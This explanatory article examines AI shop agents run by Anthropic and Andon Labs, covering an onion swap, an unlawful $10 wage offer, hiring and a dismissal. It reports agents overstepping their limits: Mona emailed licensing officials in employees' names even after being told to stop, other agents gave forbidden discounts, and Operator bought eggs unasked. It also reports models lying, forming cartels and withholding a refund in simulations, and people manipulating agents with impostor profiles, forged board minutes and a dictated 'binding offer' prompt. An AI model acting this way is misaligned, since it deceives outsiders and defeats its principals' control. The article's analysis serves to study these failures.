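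Both exclusions refer to a "commodity", which the U.S. Code defines as a list of farm products followed by "all other goods and articles, except onions". Taken literally, this means an onion grower cannot use either exclusion. But the grower probably doesn't need them. The relevant part of the swap definition covers contracts that shift the risk of a price change without transferring ownership of anything, and a plain sale of onions transfers ownership of the onions. A court would also hesitate to find that Congress, while protecting onion growers from speculators, had made it illegal for them to sell next season's crop in advance.

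The Act plainly bans onion futures contracts on an exchange. With its principal's permission, an agent could lawfully buy corn futures through a broker to lock in a price, but it could not lawfully buy onion futures that way, no matter who approved the trade.

### The bet in Seymour Cash's terms

Cash turned the engineer's request into a cash-settled contract on 400 pounds of onions, with a baseline of $0.65 a pound, or $260. At four possible January prices, it would have worked out like this:

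| January price per pound | Engineer pays the wholesaler | Shop's side of the settlement | Engineer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Receives $60 | $260 |
| $0.65 | $260 | Nothing | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Pays $60 | $260 |
| $1.30 | $520 | Pays $260 | $260 |

If the price rises to $1.30, double the fixed price, the shop loses as much as the onions were supposed to cost. Each further cent adds $4 to the loss, which has no upper limit.

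The shop stood to lose far more on the bet than it could gain. In the crash of 1955–56, onions lost about 96% of their price in seven months. A fall of that size would have earned the shop about $250. A rise by the same factor would have taken the price to almost $18 a pound and cost the shop about $6,890. Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 for the quarter so far in its message requiring its approval for financial decisions.

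A forward contract can carry the same risk. If the shop had promised delivery at $0.65 and waited until January to buy the onions, it would have gained or lost the same amounts. But it could have avoided that risk by fixing its own price with a wholesaler on the day it made the promise. If it paid $0.65 a pound and followed Cash's rule of a margin of at least 50%, it would have charged the engineer at least $1.30 and made at least $260, whatever happened to the market price. The engineer might well have refused, but the offer would have been lawful.

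### Why the cash-settled contract was probably unlawful

Cash's terms fall outside the Onion Futures Act because the parties were not on an exchange and the shop was not selling any onions. But the terms closely fit the definition of a swap. They provided for a payment that depended on the January price, moved the risk of a price change from the engineer to the shop, and gave neither side any ownership of the other's onions.

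The law doesn't count onions as a commodity. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and swaps, had to address this after the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation, restricted swaps in agricultural commodities. The CFTC's *Agricultural Commodity Definition* (2011) includes vegetables in general, along with fruit, beer, shrimp and plywood, but not onions, because something that is not a commodity cannot be an agricultural commodity. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the CFTC reasoned that a swap does not have to be based on a commodity, so onion swaps would be permissible. The definition of a swap does extend to payments based on "property of any kind". Representatives of the onion industry protested that allowing onion swaps could bring back the kind of trading that Congress had ended.

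So onion swaps can be legal, but not for everyone. Under section 2(e) of the same title of the U.S. Code, only an "eligible contract participant" may enter into a swap away from a designated exchange. This is a test of wealth and sophistication:

- A company qualifies if it has total assets of more than $10 million. It can also qualify with a net worth of more than $1 million if it makes the swap in connection with its business or to manage a business risk.
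- An individual qualifies with more than $10 million invested on a discretionary basis. The threshold falls to $5 million if the swap manages a risk from something the person owns or owes, or is reasonably likely to own or owe.

Anthropic did not report the engineer's finances, but very few people pass this test. Whether the shop passes depends on who its principal was. Anthropic would pass easily, and Andon Labs might, depending on its balance sheet, but a separate business with the shop's revenue would fail.

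If Anthropic was the principal, the customer would have broken section 2(e) and the shop would not, because the section applies to the person who is not eligible. A regulator could still pursue the shop for inducing the violation, but it would have to show that the shop acted wilfully, which would be hard if no person at the shop had read the terms. The engineer could not have fixed the problem by moving the deal to an exchange, because the 1958 Act had banned trading onion futures on exchanges.

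A lawyer defending the deal would probably argue that it was an ordinary consumer arrangement. In 2012 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission said that they did not regard certain everyday contracts, such as a household's agreement to buy heating oil at a fixed price, as swaps. The engineer also wanted a fixed price and meant to buy real onions. But unlike a heating-oil company, the shop would not have delivered anything, and 400 pounds is a lot of onions for a household. The argument that Cash's terms were a swap looks stronger, though a regulator would be unlikely to pursue a $260 deal.

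The timing also matters, because Section 2(e) makes it unlawful to "enter into" the swap, and Cash had only proposed terms when the other employee objected. On Anthropic's account, nobody had yet broken the rule.

If the parties had gone ahead with the swap, the shop's operator could not have avoided liability just by blaming the software. The U.S. Code treats the act of any "agent, or other person acting for" a company as the company's own act if it falls within the scope of their employment or office. The statute defines a person as an individual or an organisation, so the provision does not clearly cover Claudius and Cash. But a court that treated them as tools would not need the provision, because the company would have entered into the swap itself.

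### The $10 wage

California's minimum wage was $16.50 an hour throughout 2025. San Francisco's was $18.67 until 30 June and $19.18 from 1 July, and employers in the city must pay the higher local rate. Anthropic compared the offer with California's minimum, which suggests that the thefts were in San Francisco. Cash's message about financial approvals set targets for the third quarter, so the applicable minimum was more likely $19.18, and Claudius was offering little more than half of that.

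Moving the job to one of the shop's other sites would not have made the $10 wage lawful. New York City's minimum was also $16.50, and in London workers aged 21 or over were entitled to £12.21 from April 2025. But an employer could lawfully have paid $10 in a state that follows the federal minimum of $7.25, such as Texas. An agent therefore needs to know where a person will work to judge whether a wage is lawful.

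At $19.18 an hour, an eight-hour day would cost $153.44, which makes the plan look even worse as business.

California's Bureau of Security and Investigative Services administers separate rules on who may work as a guard. A guard employed by a security company must pass a criminal background check, complete training and hold a registration, usually called a guard card. The company needs a licence. Different rules apply to unarmed guards whom a business employs directly to protect itself. Such a guard must register if security is her primary duty, her job requires a uniform that identifies her as a security officer, and she is likely to deal with the public. Her employer must then register too.

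An office worker who agreed to watch a fridge in a staff lunchroom would probably not have needed to register, because she would have had another job, no uniform and no contact with the public. But an agent that hired a uniformed guard to stand beside a vending machine in a public lobby would have to check the guard's registration as well as her pay.

Calling the guard an independent contractor would not avoid the minimum wage. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hirer shows, among other things, that the worker runs an independent business of the same kind. The guard is a colleague from the Education team, who does not run a security business. If she did, she would need the licence that the state requires of security companies.

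### What happens to an unlawful promise

Courts often refuse to enforce an unlawful contract. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of contract law, a promise is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Suppose Cash's terms had become a contract and onions had risen to $0.80. The engineer pays a wholesaler $320 and asks the shop for $60, but the shop refuses. A court that considered the contract an unlawful swap might well leave the engineer with the loss. If the price had fallen to $0.50 instead, the shop would have had the same trouble collecting $60 from the engineer.

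The Commodity Exchange Act protects some swaps from this result. If both parties are eligible contract participants, or reasonably believed to be, neither can escape the contract merely because it fails to meet certain requirements of the Act. The engineer and the shop would probably not have had that protection. The engineer could argue instead that Congress restricted private swaps to protect people of ordinary means, and that refusing to enforce the shop's promise would punish the person the rule was meant to help. Courts sometimes accept such arguments, so the outcome is uncertain.

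Older cases treat contracts of this kind as gambling. In Irwin v. Williar (1884), the Supreme Court said that a contract for future delivery is valid if the parties mean to deliver the goods, but is a wager if they mean only to pay each other the difference in price. Cash's terms openly provided for paying the difference. The engineer's best reply would be that they were going to buy real onions and wanted protection from a price rise, so at least one side was not gambling.

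The law treats an unlawful wage differently. Refusing to enforce the whole agreement would hurt the worker, so the law replaces the unlawful term and keeps the duty to pay. California's Labor Code lets an underpaid employee recover the difference "notwithstanding any agreement to work for a lesser wage". If the guard had worked one eight-hour day in San Francisco for $80, she could have claimed the missing $73.44, with interest and reasonable legal fees. Workers paid less than the state minimum can usually claim further damages. The shop could not defend itself by showing that she had agreed to $10 or that it sincerely believed the wage was fair.

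She might not need to prove that Claudius could bind the company. In California, to employ someone includes to "suffer or permit" them to work. In Martinez v. Combs (2010), the state's Supreme Court explained that a business can be liable under this test if it knows someone is working for it without having been properly hired and could prevent the work but doesn't. So if a manager saw the guard at the fridge every day and let her carry on, the company could owe her wages, at a higher rate than the agent had promised, even if she lost the argument about apparent authority.

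The shop therefore risks making a promise about the onions that nobody can enforce, and perhaps attracting a regulator's attention. The business with the job offer, however, has to honour it on better terms than its agent offered.

### Authorised or not, lawful or not

Authority and legality vary independently, so a shop's deals can fall into four groups.

| | Lawful | Unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| **Authorised** | Claudius orders snacks from a wholesaler, within the limits in its instructions. | A manager tells Claudius to hire a guard in San Francisco at $10 an hour, and it does. |
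| **Not authorised** | Claudius offers a guard $20 an hour without asking anyone. | Claudius offers a guard $10 an hour without asking anyone. |

The real job offer belongs in the bottom right cell. The cash-settled onion contract probably does too, although its legal status is less certain.

If someone with the power to approve a deal does so, the deal moves from the bottom row to the top but stays in the same column. To make an unlawful deal lawful, the shop has to change the terms, for example by paying the guard $19.18 or by delivering the onions. If a manager had approved the $10 wage, the guard could have proved more easily that the company had hired her, but the company would still have owed her the legal minimum.

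## Other agents that bought, hired and made promises

Claudius offered a job without authority and at an illegal wage. Other AI agents have since hired people with their principal's permission, while some have bought things nobody asked for or sold goods for almost nothing. Most of the well-documented cases involve Andon Labs, and the latest dates from August 2026.

An agent can do damage by making a foolish deal, even if the deal is legal and within its authority. But a very foolish deal may exceed that authority, because a shop that lets an agent set prices hasn't agreed to give its stock away. If a customer poses as the agent's boss and tells it to sell a laptop for $5, the agent may believe it has permission, but it has no actual authority because its real boss didn't approve the sale.

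### Hiring with permission

Andon Labs built an agent called Bengt for its own office, as a less restricted version of the one that runs its vending machines. Its founders told Latent Space that they monitored Bengt closely but gave it a phone number, a camera, internet access, and email and spending "without any limits". In *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company says it asked Bengt to get a gym assembled. The agent found a gig worker online, phoned him with instructions, watched him through the camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. If the minimum wage meant is San Francisco's $19.18 an hour, the worker earned about $192 an hour, or 19 times what Claudius offered its security officer.

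Bengt acted within its authority. It could not do physical work, so it had to hire somebody as a step towards what its principal had asked for, and the open budget covered the fee. Andon Labs, which bore the cost, saw the pay as a point in Bengt's favour, though a thriftier principal might call it unwise.

The company did criticise Bengt for not telling the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching him. When the company phoned the worker afterwards, he said he had already guessed that Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot", and that he had no complaints. Someone else might have refused to work on camera for an employer they couldn't see. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale, but only where there is intent to deceive, which silence alone may not prove.

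When the founders asked Bengt to train a face-recognition model on them, it offered, on its own initiative, to buy one of them, Axel Backlund, something from Amazon if he stood in front of the camera. An unlimited budget arguably covers that offer too, and a company that sets no limits will find it hard to say afterwards which of its agent's offers went too far.

Luna, the agent that manages a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, had more specific permission to hire. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and told Luna to create a shop there with the company's credit card. The only requirements were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. NBC News reports that Luna's initial instructions also listed, as a priority before opening, hiring an employee to run the shop day to day. Luna advertised on Indeed,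 where Felix Johnson, the shop's "store lead", found the job.

Claudius's defender had to argue that a shop "owner" may hire a guard, but no such argument is needed for Luna, whose principal told it to hire.

Luna's other powers are less clear. According to the company's launch post, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs let the agent "do whatever it wanted" with the premises. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* lists stock, prices, opening hours, supplier contracts and the choice of staff among the decisions that Luna could make. But people at Andon Labs opened Luna's bank and email accounts, and NBC News found that they still approved significant purchases. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Andon Market's name, Luna claims to make most decisions without human input and to ask "the Board" about matters such as broken tools or strategic uncertainties.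 These accounts can all be true if the approval rule applies only to large orders, but a supplier would have no way of knowing how large an order must be to need approval.

Reports also differ on how many people Luna hired. Fortune (2026) counted two full-time workers in June, and the founders mentioned two people to Latent Space. In August an employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had worked there part-time from the start and was one of three people Luna had hired. A third hire after the spring would explain the higher number, but it wouldn't explain how he could have been there part-time from the start if the first two hires were both full-time.

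The sources agree that Andon Labs is the legal employer. Fortune quotes the company's assurance that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and its promise of guaranteed pay and fair wages. The staff therefore do not need to show that Luna appeared to have authority to hire them, because Andon Labs has the power to employ them and has accepted that it is their employer.

Andon Labs repeated the arrangement at a café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the team told Mona to try to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Mona then arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for handling food and for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. All of this fell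 within its instructions, because the café needed power and staff to open.

According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises Andon Labs' post of 4 May, Mona hired two baristas and rejected an applicant as underqualified for speciality coffee. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) mentions only one member of staff on site. Andon Labs' figure is better evidence of the number of hires, and both accounts can be right if the baristas work alone in shifts. Andon Labs formally employs these baristas too.

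### The dismissal at Andon Market

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee and said that, as far as it knew, no AI boss had done so before. The details in the company's own account show that Luna played a much smaller part than the announcement suggests.

The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes Andon Labs' post of 14 August. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and the company admitted that "we had to remind her to act."

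The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports, from the conversation logs, that Andon Labs reminded Luna of its own rules by asking it to search its memory for them, and then asked it to assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended parting ways. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires reports that Luna had told them a conversation would be the best way to do it, so a human had to hold it.

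Andon Labs raised the question, checked the answer and dismissed its own employee. Luna only made a recommendation, and not a very independent one, because being asked to reread the lateness policy and then judge a worker who was late three times out of four suggested which answer was expected. The company had the authority to dismiss the worker, whatever Luna's powers were. The colleague who spoke to Pirate Wires described his boss as "a damn near non-entity", but he confirmed the dismissal and was not troubled by it.

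Luna's main failing was leniency. The Next Web reported that Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training over several months. Lukas Petersson, another founder of Andon Labs, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

California courts sometimes treat an employer's written policies as evidence of an implied promise about how it will dismiss people. An agent that writes a staff handbook may therefore be making commitments to every employee. Luna wrote one and lost track of the commitments it had made.

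### Foolish purchases and promises

Mona had authority to buy supplies and used it badly. Its purchases included 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, according to PYMNTS. It also ordered about 50 pounds of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and paid for expensive emergency deliveries instead. One arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in for it on his day off. Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

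Each of these orders was authorised, lawful and binding. The wholesaler could insist on payment for the eggs, and Andon Labs could not argue that Mona lacked authority, because it had told Mona to buy food. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that in June a screen on the café wall showed 18,486 kronor remaining from a starting stake of 300,000, a loss of 93.8% in under three months. Some of that loss may be the ordinary cost of opening a café.

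Mona also made some reasonable promises. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, about $3.17 each, which people could claim later with QR codes. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. The coffee deal resembles the Anthropic engineer's original request for onions, but it was closer to the agent's job and just as lawful.

But Mona clearly exceeded its authority when it wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again in another employee's name. After the first rebuke, Mona couldn't reasonably have believed that it had permission. The licensing officials had good reason to trust the emails, because they appeared to come from named people at the company applying for the licence.

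Andon Labs' vending agents made much larger promises in 2025. In one deployment, which Andon Labs described in its August 2025 report, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" and priced everything at $1, including special orders. It agreed to sell one customer a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. Another customer asked to buy store credit and, after correcting the agent's arithmetic in his own favour, got it to offer $50,000 of credit for $1,000. The agent then let him use $1,000 of the new credit to pay the bill. After he had also paid $13 for his other orders, he had $48,987 left:

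50,000 − 1,000 − 13 = 48,987

When someone asked whether the Happy Hour was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance. The agent put the cost of the goods at about $493,345, against $40 of revenue. It also reported the $1,000 as a cash investment, although it had just let the customer pay with credit. It eventually cancelled the Happy Hour orders.

The agents in this network had the power to set prices, so a court could not rule that merely quoting one exceeded their authority. Still, their job was to run a business, and nobody who understood that could have believed it included selling trucks for a dollar. The customers would also have had trouble enforcing the deals, because anyone offered a Cybertruck for $1 knows there has been a mistake. Andon Labs also observed agents giving discounts after being explicitly told not to. Those discounts were certainly unauthorised,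 but a customer who got 10% off a drink would have had no reason to suspect it and could probably have held the shop to the price.

A consumer's own agent can overstep in the same way. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf. He asked it to find cheap eggs that a shop could deliver. He had authorised only a search, but Operator bought a dozen through his Instacart account for $31.43, including delivery and other charges, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask users for confirmation before buying anything, but that safeguard failed. The grocer had no sign that anything was wrong, because the order looked like an ordinary purchase from a customer's account with a stored card. Fowler noticed the purchase himself and paid for it.

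The sum was small, but this is one of the clearest examples of an agent making a real purchase beyond its authority, because nobody tricked Operator and the seller was a real business, not part of a test.

### Deals that people obtained by deception

On Slack, the vending agents could originally see only each user's name. Some users created profiles identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs still required a person for the final step of a purchase, so nobody placed an order or lost money. The impostors could not have enforced the deal, because they knew the permission was fake and apparent authority protects only people who reasonably believe the agent has authority.

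Reporters at The Wall Street Journal, where Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in 2025, used persuasion and then forged papers on its agent, Claudius. The agent was supposed to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but the newsroom quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). In Joanna Stern's account for the Journal, reporters talked Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock in the first version of the trial. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and a live fish, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Stern had to approve each purchase in that version, so she presumably let these through as part of the test.

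In the second version, Seymour Cash's job was to supervise Claudius. The reporter Katherine Long produced a document that described the shop as a public-benefit company with a mission to bring fun to the newsroom. She also produced minutes of a meeting at which a nonexistent board had suspended Cash's approval powers and all for-profit sales. Cash argued at first but then accepted the documents, and everything became free again.

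Long could not have held the business to a decision she had forged. A colleague who took a free snack without knowing about the forgery would have had a better case, because the Journal had let the agent set prices and the agent had set this one at zero. The agents probably had no reliable way to check whether a board had met. Andon Labs had seen another agent create its own board of directors and appoint a trusted customer as chairman.

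Claudius also offered to buy stun guns for the newsroom. New York City bans the public from possessing them, so the purchase would have been illegal even if Stern, Cash and a real board had approved it.

The best-known example is older and simpler. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology executive, used a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything a customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. Then he asked for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer took the chatbot down, and Bakke did not get the car. The chatbot was not an AI agent in the full sense, because it could make promises but could not place orders or transfer a car.

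Bakke had dictated the promise himself, so he could hardly claim to have trusted it. Jake Moffatt, by contrast, asked Air Canada's chatbot an honest question and got a believable answer, and he recovered his money. Businesses should probably worry more about chatbot promises that sound like something they would offer than about ones like the $1 car.

### People who never agreed to take part

Newsroom reporters and Anthropic engineers knew they were dealing with an experiment, but Mona's suppliers and the Stockholm police had not agreed to take part in one. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that Andon Labs is taking time from people who never opted in. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, which the police sent back for revision. When it made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several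 emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". Willison argues that such experiments "need to keep their own human operators in-the-loop" when an agent's actions affect outsiders.

Workers can also object, even if they are paid. Claw Times, a much weaker source than the others, quotes a painter who completed a mural for Luna and complained of "AI experiments that ultimately serve only themselves". Mona's baristas at least knew who their manager was, but Mona often messaged them outside working hours.

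Andon Labs' main reply is that agents will manage businesses anyway, so it is better to find the problems early. "We're doing this because we believe this future is coming regardless," the founders said in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Euronews (2026) that the company wanted to see which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people, before the practice becomes common. The founders also hope that a record of the failures will make AI employers better for their staff.

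This is a fair reason for running the café, but it doesn't explain why the police should help to test it. Andon Labs can learn much of what it wants to know from the agent's drafts. In 2025 one of its vending agents wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asking to license algorithms for a client, a customer who was only pretending to have $1 million to spend. A human reviewer stopped the email, so nobody at the university had to answer it. Andon Labs still learned what the agent would have done, and used the draft as an example in its report.

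The best argument for letting messages go out is that some failures only appear over a long exchange. A reviewer who blocks the first bad order never sees how the agent would have handled the supplier's reply. The burden is small and perhaps acceptable for a supplier who is paid for its eggs. It is harder to justify for a licensing office that received emails in the names of people who had not written them, particularly when this happened a second time.

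### The cases compared

| Case | Instruction and powers | Commitment | Who noticed | Who bore the cost | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengt's gym worker | Get a gym assembled; no spending limit | Hire at ten times the minimum wage | Andon Labs; the worker guessed he was dealing with a bot | Andon Labs | Authorised, but Bengt did not disclose that it was an AI or the camera |
| Luna's staff | Create a shop and hire for it; budget under $100,000 | Two or three jobs | No dispute | Andon Labs | Authorised |
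| Mona's contracts and hires | Run a café and work out the details | Utilities, permits, two jobs | No dispute | Andon Labs | Authorised |
| Mona's surplus stock | Same | Eggs, napkins, emergency orders | Baristas | Andon Labs; time of staff and suppliers | Authorised but unwise |
| Mona's emails to officials | Same, then an order to stop | Statements in colleagues' names | Andon Labs | Officials and the colleagues | Beyond authority; deception by the agent |
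| "Happy Hour" | Set prices and run a business | $1 Cybertruck, $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Someone who questioned its viability | Little or nobody, since the agent cancelled the orders | Probably beyond authority |
| $5 MacBooks | Sell goods; a person completes purchases | Resale at $5 each | Andon Labs | Nobody | Obtained by deception |
| Newsroom machine | Stock, price and make a profit | Free stock, a PlayStation, an offer of stun guns | Reporters | The shop | Obtained by deception; the stun guns unlawful |
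| Operator's eggs | Find cheap eggs; access to an account | $31.43 order | Fowler | Fowler | Beyond authority |
| $1 Tahoe | Answer a dealer's customers; no power to sell | "Binding" offer of a car | The dealer | Nobody | Obtained by manipulation; beyond authority |

Most of these commitments were lawful, and most of the trouble came from bad judgement or from people who set out to fool the agent. The table can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody has published a total to compare these cases with, such as the number of deals that agents made in the same period. Andon Labs reported more than 500 users and $14,000 of sales from its first seven vending machines, but not how many promises the agents made or how many were unauthorised.

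Even a set of cases with no failures says less than it seems to. Bengt's worker, Luna's three employees and Mona's two baristas make six hires, all within the agents' authority. Suppose that a proportion p of all hires by AI agents went beyond authority. The chance of seeing six good ones in a row would be

(1 − p)⁶

which is still about 5% when p is 0.39. Six good hires are therefore just about compatible with a world in which nearly four in ten go wrong, and that assumes that somebody picked the six at random. In fact, all of them come from one company, which told Luna to hire, left Bengt and Mona to work out for themselves that they needed people, and watched what all three did.

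Publicity can make unauthorised commitments seem either more or less common than they are. The story of a truck for $1 spreads much further than news of a thousand correct orders for crisps, but a business whose agent gives an ordinary customer an unauthorised discount has good reasons to honour it and keep quiet.

Incident databases inherit these problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a monitor of AI incidents. *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) is its entry on the dismissal at Andon Market. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the firing to the AI and omits the people who prompted, reviewed and carried out the decision. Anyone counting such entries would record this one as an AI acting alone.

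Agents may also hire people less often than the headlines imply. Futurism reports that a reporter named Rogers offered his services on a site where AI agents can hire humans. He got no messages when he asked for $20 an hour, below the site's default of $50, and still got none after lowering his rate to $5. This is one person's experience on one site, but it suggests that few agents there were looking to hire.

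Simulations can show how often a model misbehaves, because researchers can run it many times under the same conditions. Andon Labs' founders estimated that they had run each model about ten times in Vending-Bench Arena, their simulation of competing vending businesses. They told Latent Space that recent Claude models often lied and formed price cartels, which are unlawful whoever approves them, while models from OpenAI and Google almost never did. In one exchange, Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for a faulty product but never paid it, after reasoning that every dollar mattered.

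Those results depend on the instructions. When Andon Labs told models in similar tests that it would score them only on ethics, the bad behaviour stopped, and intermediate instructions led to behaviour in between. The models may also treat a simulated customer differently from a real one. Andon Labs' founders accept that two real businesses, the shop and the café, are too few to show statistically which models can make a profit.

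## Why the agents did not see the legal limits

Anthropic wrote that several of the shop's conversations on Slack revealed "concerning levels of naïveté", and its first two examples were the onion contract and the security job. Ignorance of the law probably doesn't explain the wage offer, because Claudius's underlying model had almost certainly learned that $10 an hour is illegal in California. It may explain the onion contract, although few human shopkeepers would know the rule that the contract probably broke. It can't explain why Claudius acted as if it could hire people, because the law doesn't specify what a particular shop lets its manager do.

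Researchers have since tested other agents on similar problems, and many broke rules that they could recognise when asked. In one business simulation, a newer Claude model called price-fixing illegal but later proposed it.

### Four explanations

An agent that makes an unlawful or unauthorised offer may have gone wrong in any of four ways:

1. It lacks the rule. Nothing in its training or instructions tells it that $10 an hour is too little in San Francisco.
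2. It has the rule but doesn't recall it during the task. It would give the right minimum wage if someone asked, but it is busy with a theft and nobody asks.
3. It recalls the rule, but something else outweighs it, such as a sales target or a wish to please the customer.
4. It does not know the limits of its own role. It could know employment law perfectly and still not know whether its principal lets it hire.

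Here, "know" means only that the model answers correctly when asked. An offer can have more than one explanation. Claudius's job offer may need two because it was both illegal and unauthorised.

The remedies also differ by cause. A business can give the text of the law to an agent that lacks it, and can make an agent that has the law but overlooks it check before replying. Neither step will do much for an agent that puts its target ahead of the law. An agent that lacks information about its role needs that information from its principal.

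### How to tell them apart

The easiest way to test whether the model that ran the shop knew the legal limits is to ask it in a new conversation, without the shop's instructions. Someone could ask what the minimum wage is for a guard in San Francisco, or whether a shop may promise to pay a customer the difference if onions cost more than $0.65 a pound in January. Anthropic did not report trying this.

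Asking a model "Is this lawful?" also hints that the deal may not be, so a model that answers no whenever somebody sounds worried would pass a test that contained only unlawful deals. The tester therefore has to include lawful deals, such as a $10 wage in Texas or the engineer's original request for delivered onions. The wage is a clearer test than the onions, because a model that cited the Onion Futures Act against a private deal would only be repeating the colleague's mistake.

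The remaining tests rerun the task with one thing changed. If only one explanation is at work, the results should look roughly like this:

| Change | Lacks the rule | Does not recall it | Something outweighs it | Does not know its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the law outside the task | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Tell the agent to check the law before replying | Helps only if it can look the rule up | Helps | Helps little | No help |
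| Put the rule in its instructions | Helps | Helps | Helps little | No help |
| Remove the sales target or the eager customer | No help | Helps little | Helps | No help |
| List what the agent may agree to | No help with the law | No help with the law | Helps little | Helps |

The tester would need many runs of each version, because a model's replies vary. The agent's written reasoning is also useful, because an agent that writes down the minimum wage and then offers less has not forgotten it. Anthropic published none of the reasoning behind either offer.

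It also matters whether testers look at the whole conversation or only at how it ended. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) describes MAC-Bench, a test that puts completing the task in conflict with following the rules and audits the complete record of an agent's steps. A test that checked only the outcome would count both of the shop's plans as compliant, because nobody signed a contract or started work.

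### The wage and the onions

California's minimum wage has been above $10 for every employer since 2018. Even with badly out-of-date information, Claudius would have known that its offer was too low, and it could search the web for the current figure. It is therefore much more likely to have failed to recall the rule than to have been ignorant of it. Claudius could instead have recalled the minimum and put the shop's budget first, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests this.

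Claudius's failure to see that it lacked authority needs a separate explanation. If Seymour Cash had already issued its rule on financial decisions, Claudius's belated remark about CEO approval looks like another failure of recall. But the model may have made up the remark on the spot as an excuse, in which case it is not evidence of what Claudius was considering when it made the offer.

Ignorance is more plausible for the onion contract. The 1958 Act is widely known as a curiosity, and the model's training data probably included it, but Cash's terms seem to have broken a much more obscure rule against private swaps with people of ordinary means. The colleague who objected didn't mention that rule either.

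It would be unfair to blame the agents for missing something almost anyone would have missed. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents restock a simulated inventory for 26 weeks, shows one way to separate what an agent could not have known from what it knew but failed to use. It compares each agent with a reference policy that has essentially the same information and reasons correctly from it. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than a policy that ignores the warning signs, and 1 if it matches the reference policy.

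A fair comparison for Claudius and Cash would be a sensible shopkeeper with a web browser and no lawyer. She probably wouldn't have known the rule on swaps, but she would probably have turned down the onion terms anyway because they were a bad bet. She would also have known that guards cost more than $10 an hour.

### What backing down shows

Both agents backed down as soon as somebody objected. This is consistent with the agents either not knowing the rule or failing to recall it, since the objection supplied it. An agent that had put its sales target above the law might have argued. However, an agent that defers to whoever spoke last would also have backed down.

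The onion episode gives some reason to suspect that Cash deferred to what people told it. The colleague cited a law that probably did not apply, and Cash could have said so if it had recalled the text or looked it up. Anthropic reported no such reply and no sign that Cash checked. Cash accepted the colleague's claim about the law much as it had accepted the engineer's proposal.

In the first phase, Claudius had similarly agreed with an objection but not acted on it for long. Anthropic reported that an employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the shop's customers. Claudius called this "an excellent point" and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Poor memory may partly explain this, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once and Claudius depended on notes.

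The "Big Mihir" vote is the clearest case of deference, although it involved no law. Before Seymour Cash took up its post, Claudius held a vote on what to call the new chief executive. An employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague convinced Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name. Someone then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had been elected head of the business. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and give it to Cash.

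Claudius believed an unproven claim about how people had voted, and it acted as though a vote on a name could put somebody in charge. Both mistakes concern who has authority, which is the fourth explanation. They also weaken the evidence from the job offer. If Claudius would accept an unsupported claim that Mihir was now chief executive, it would probably also have accepted a claim that it could not hire people, whether or not that was true.

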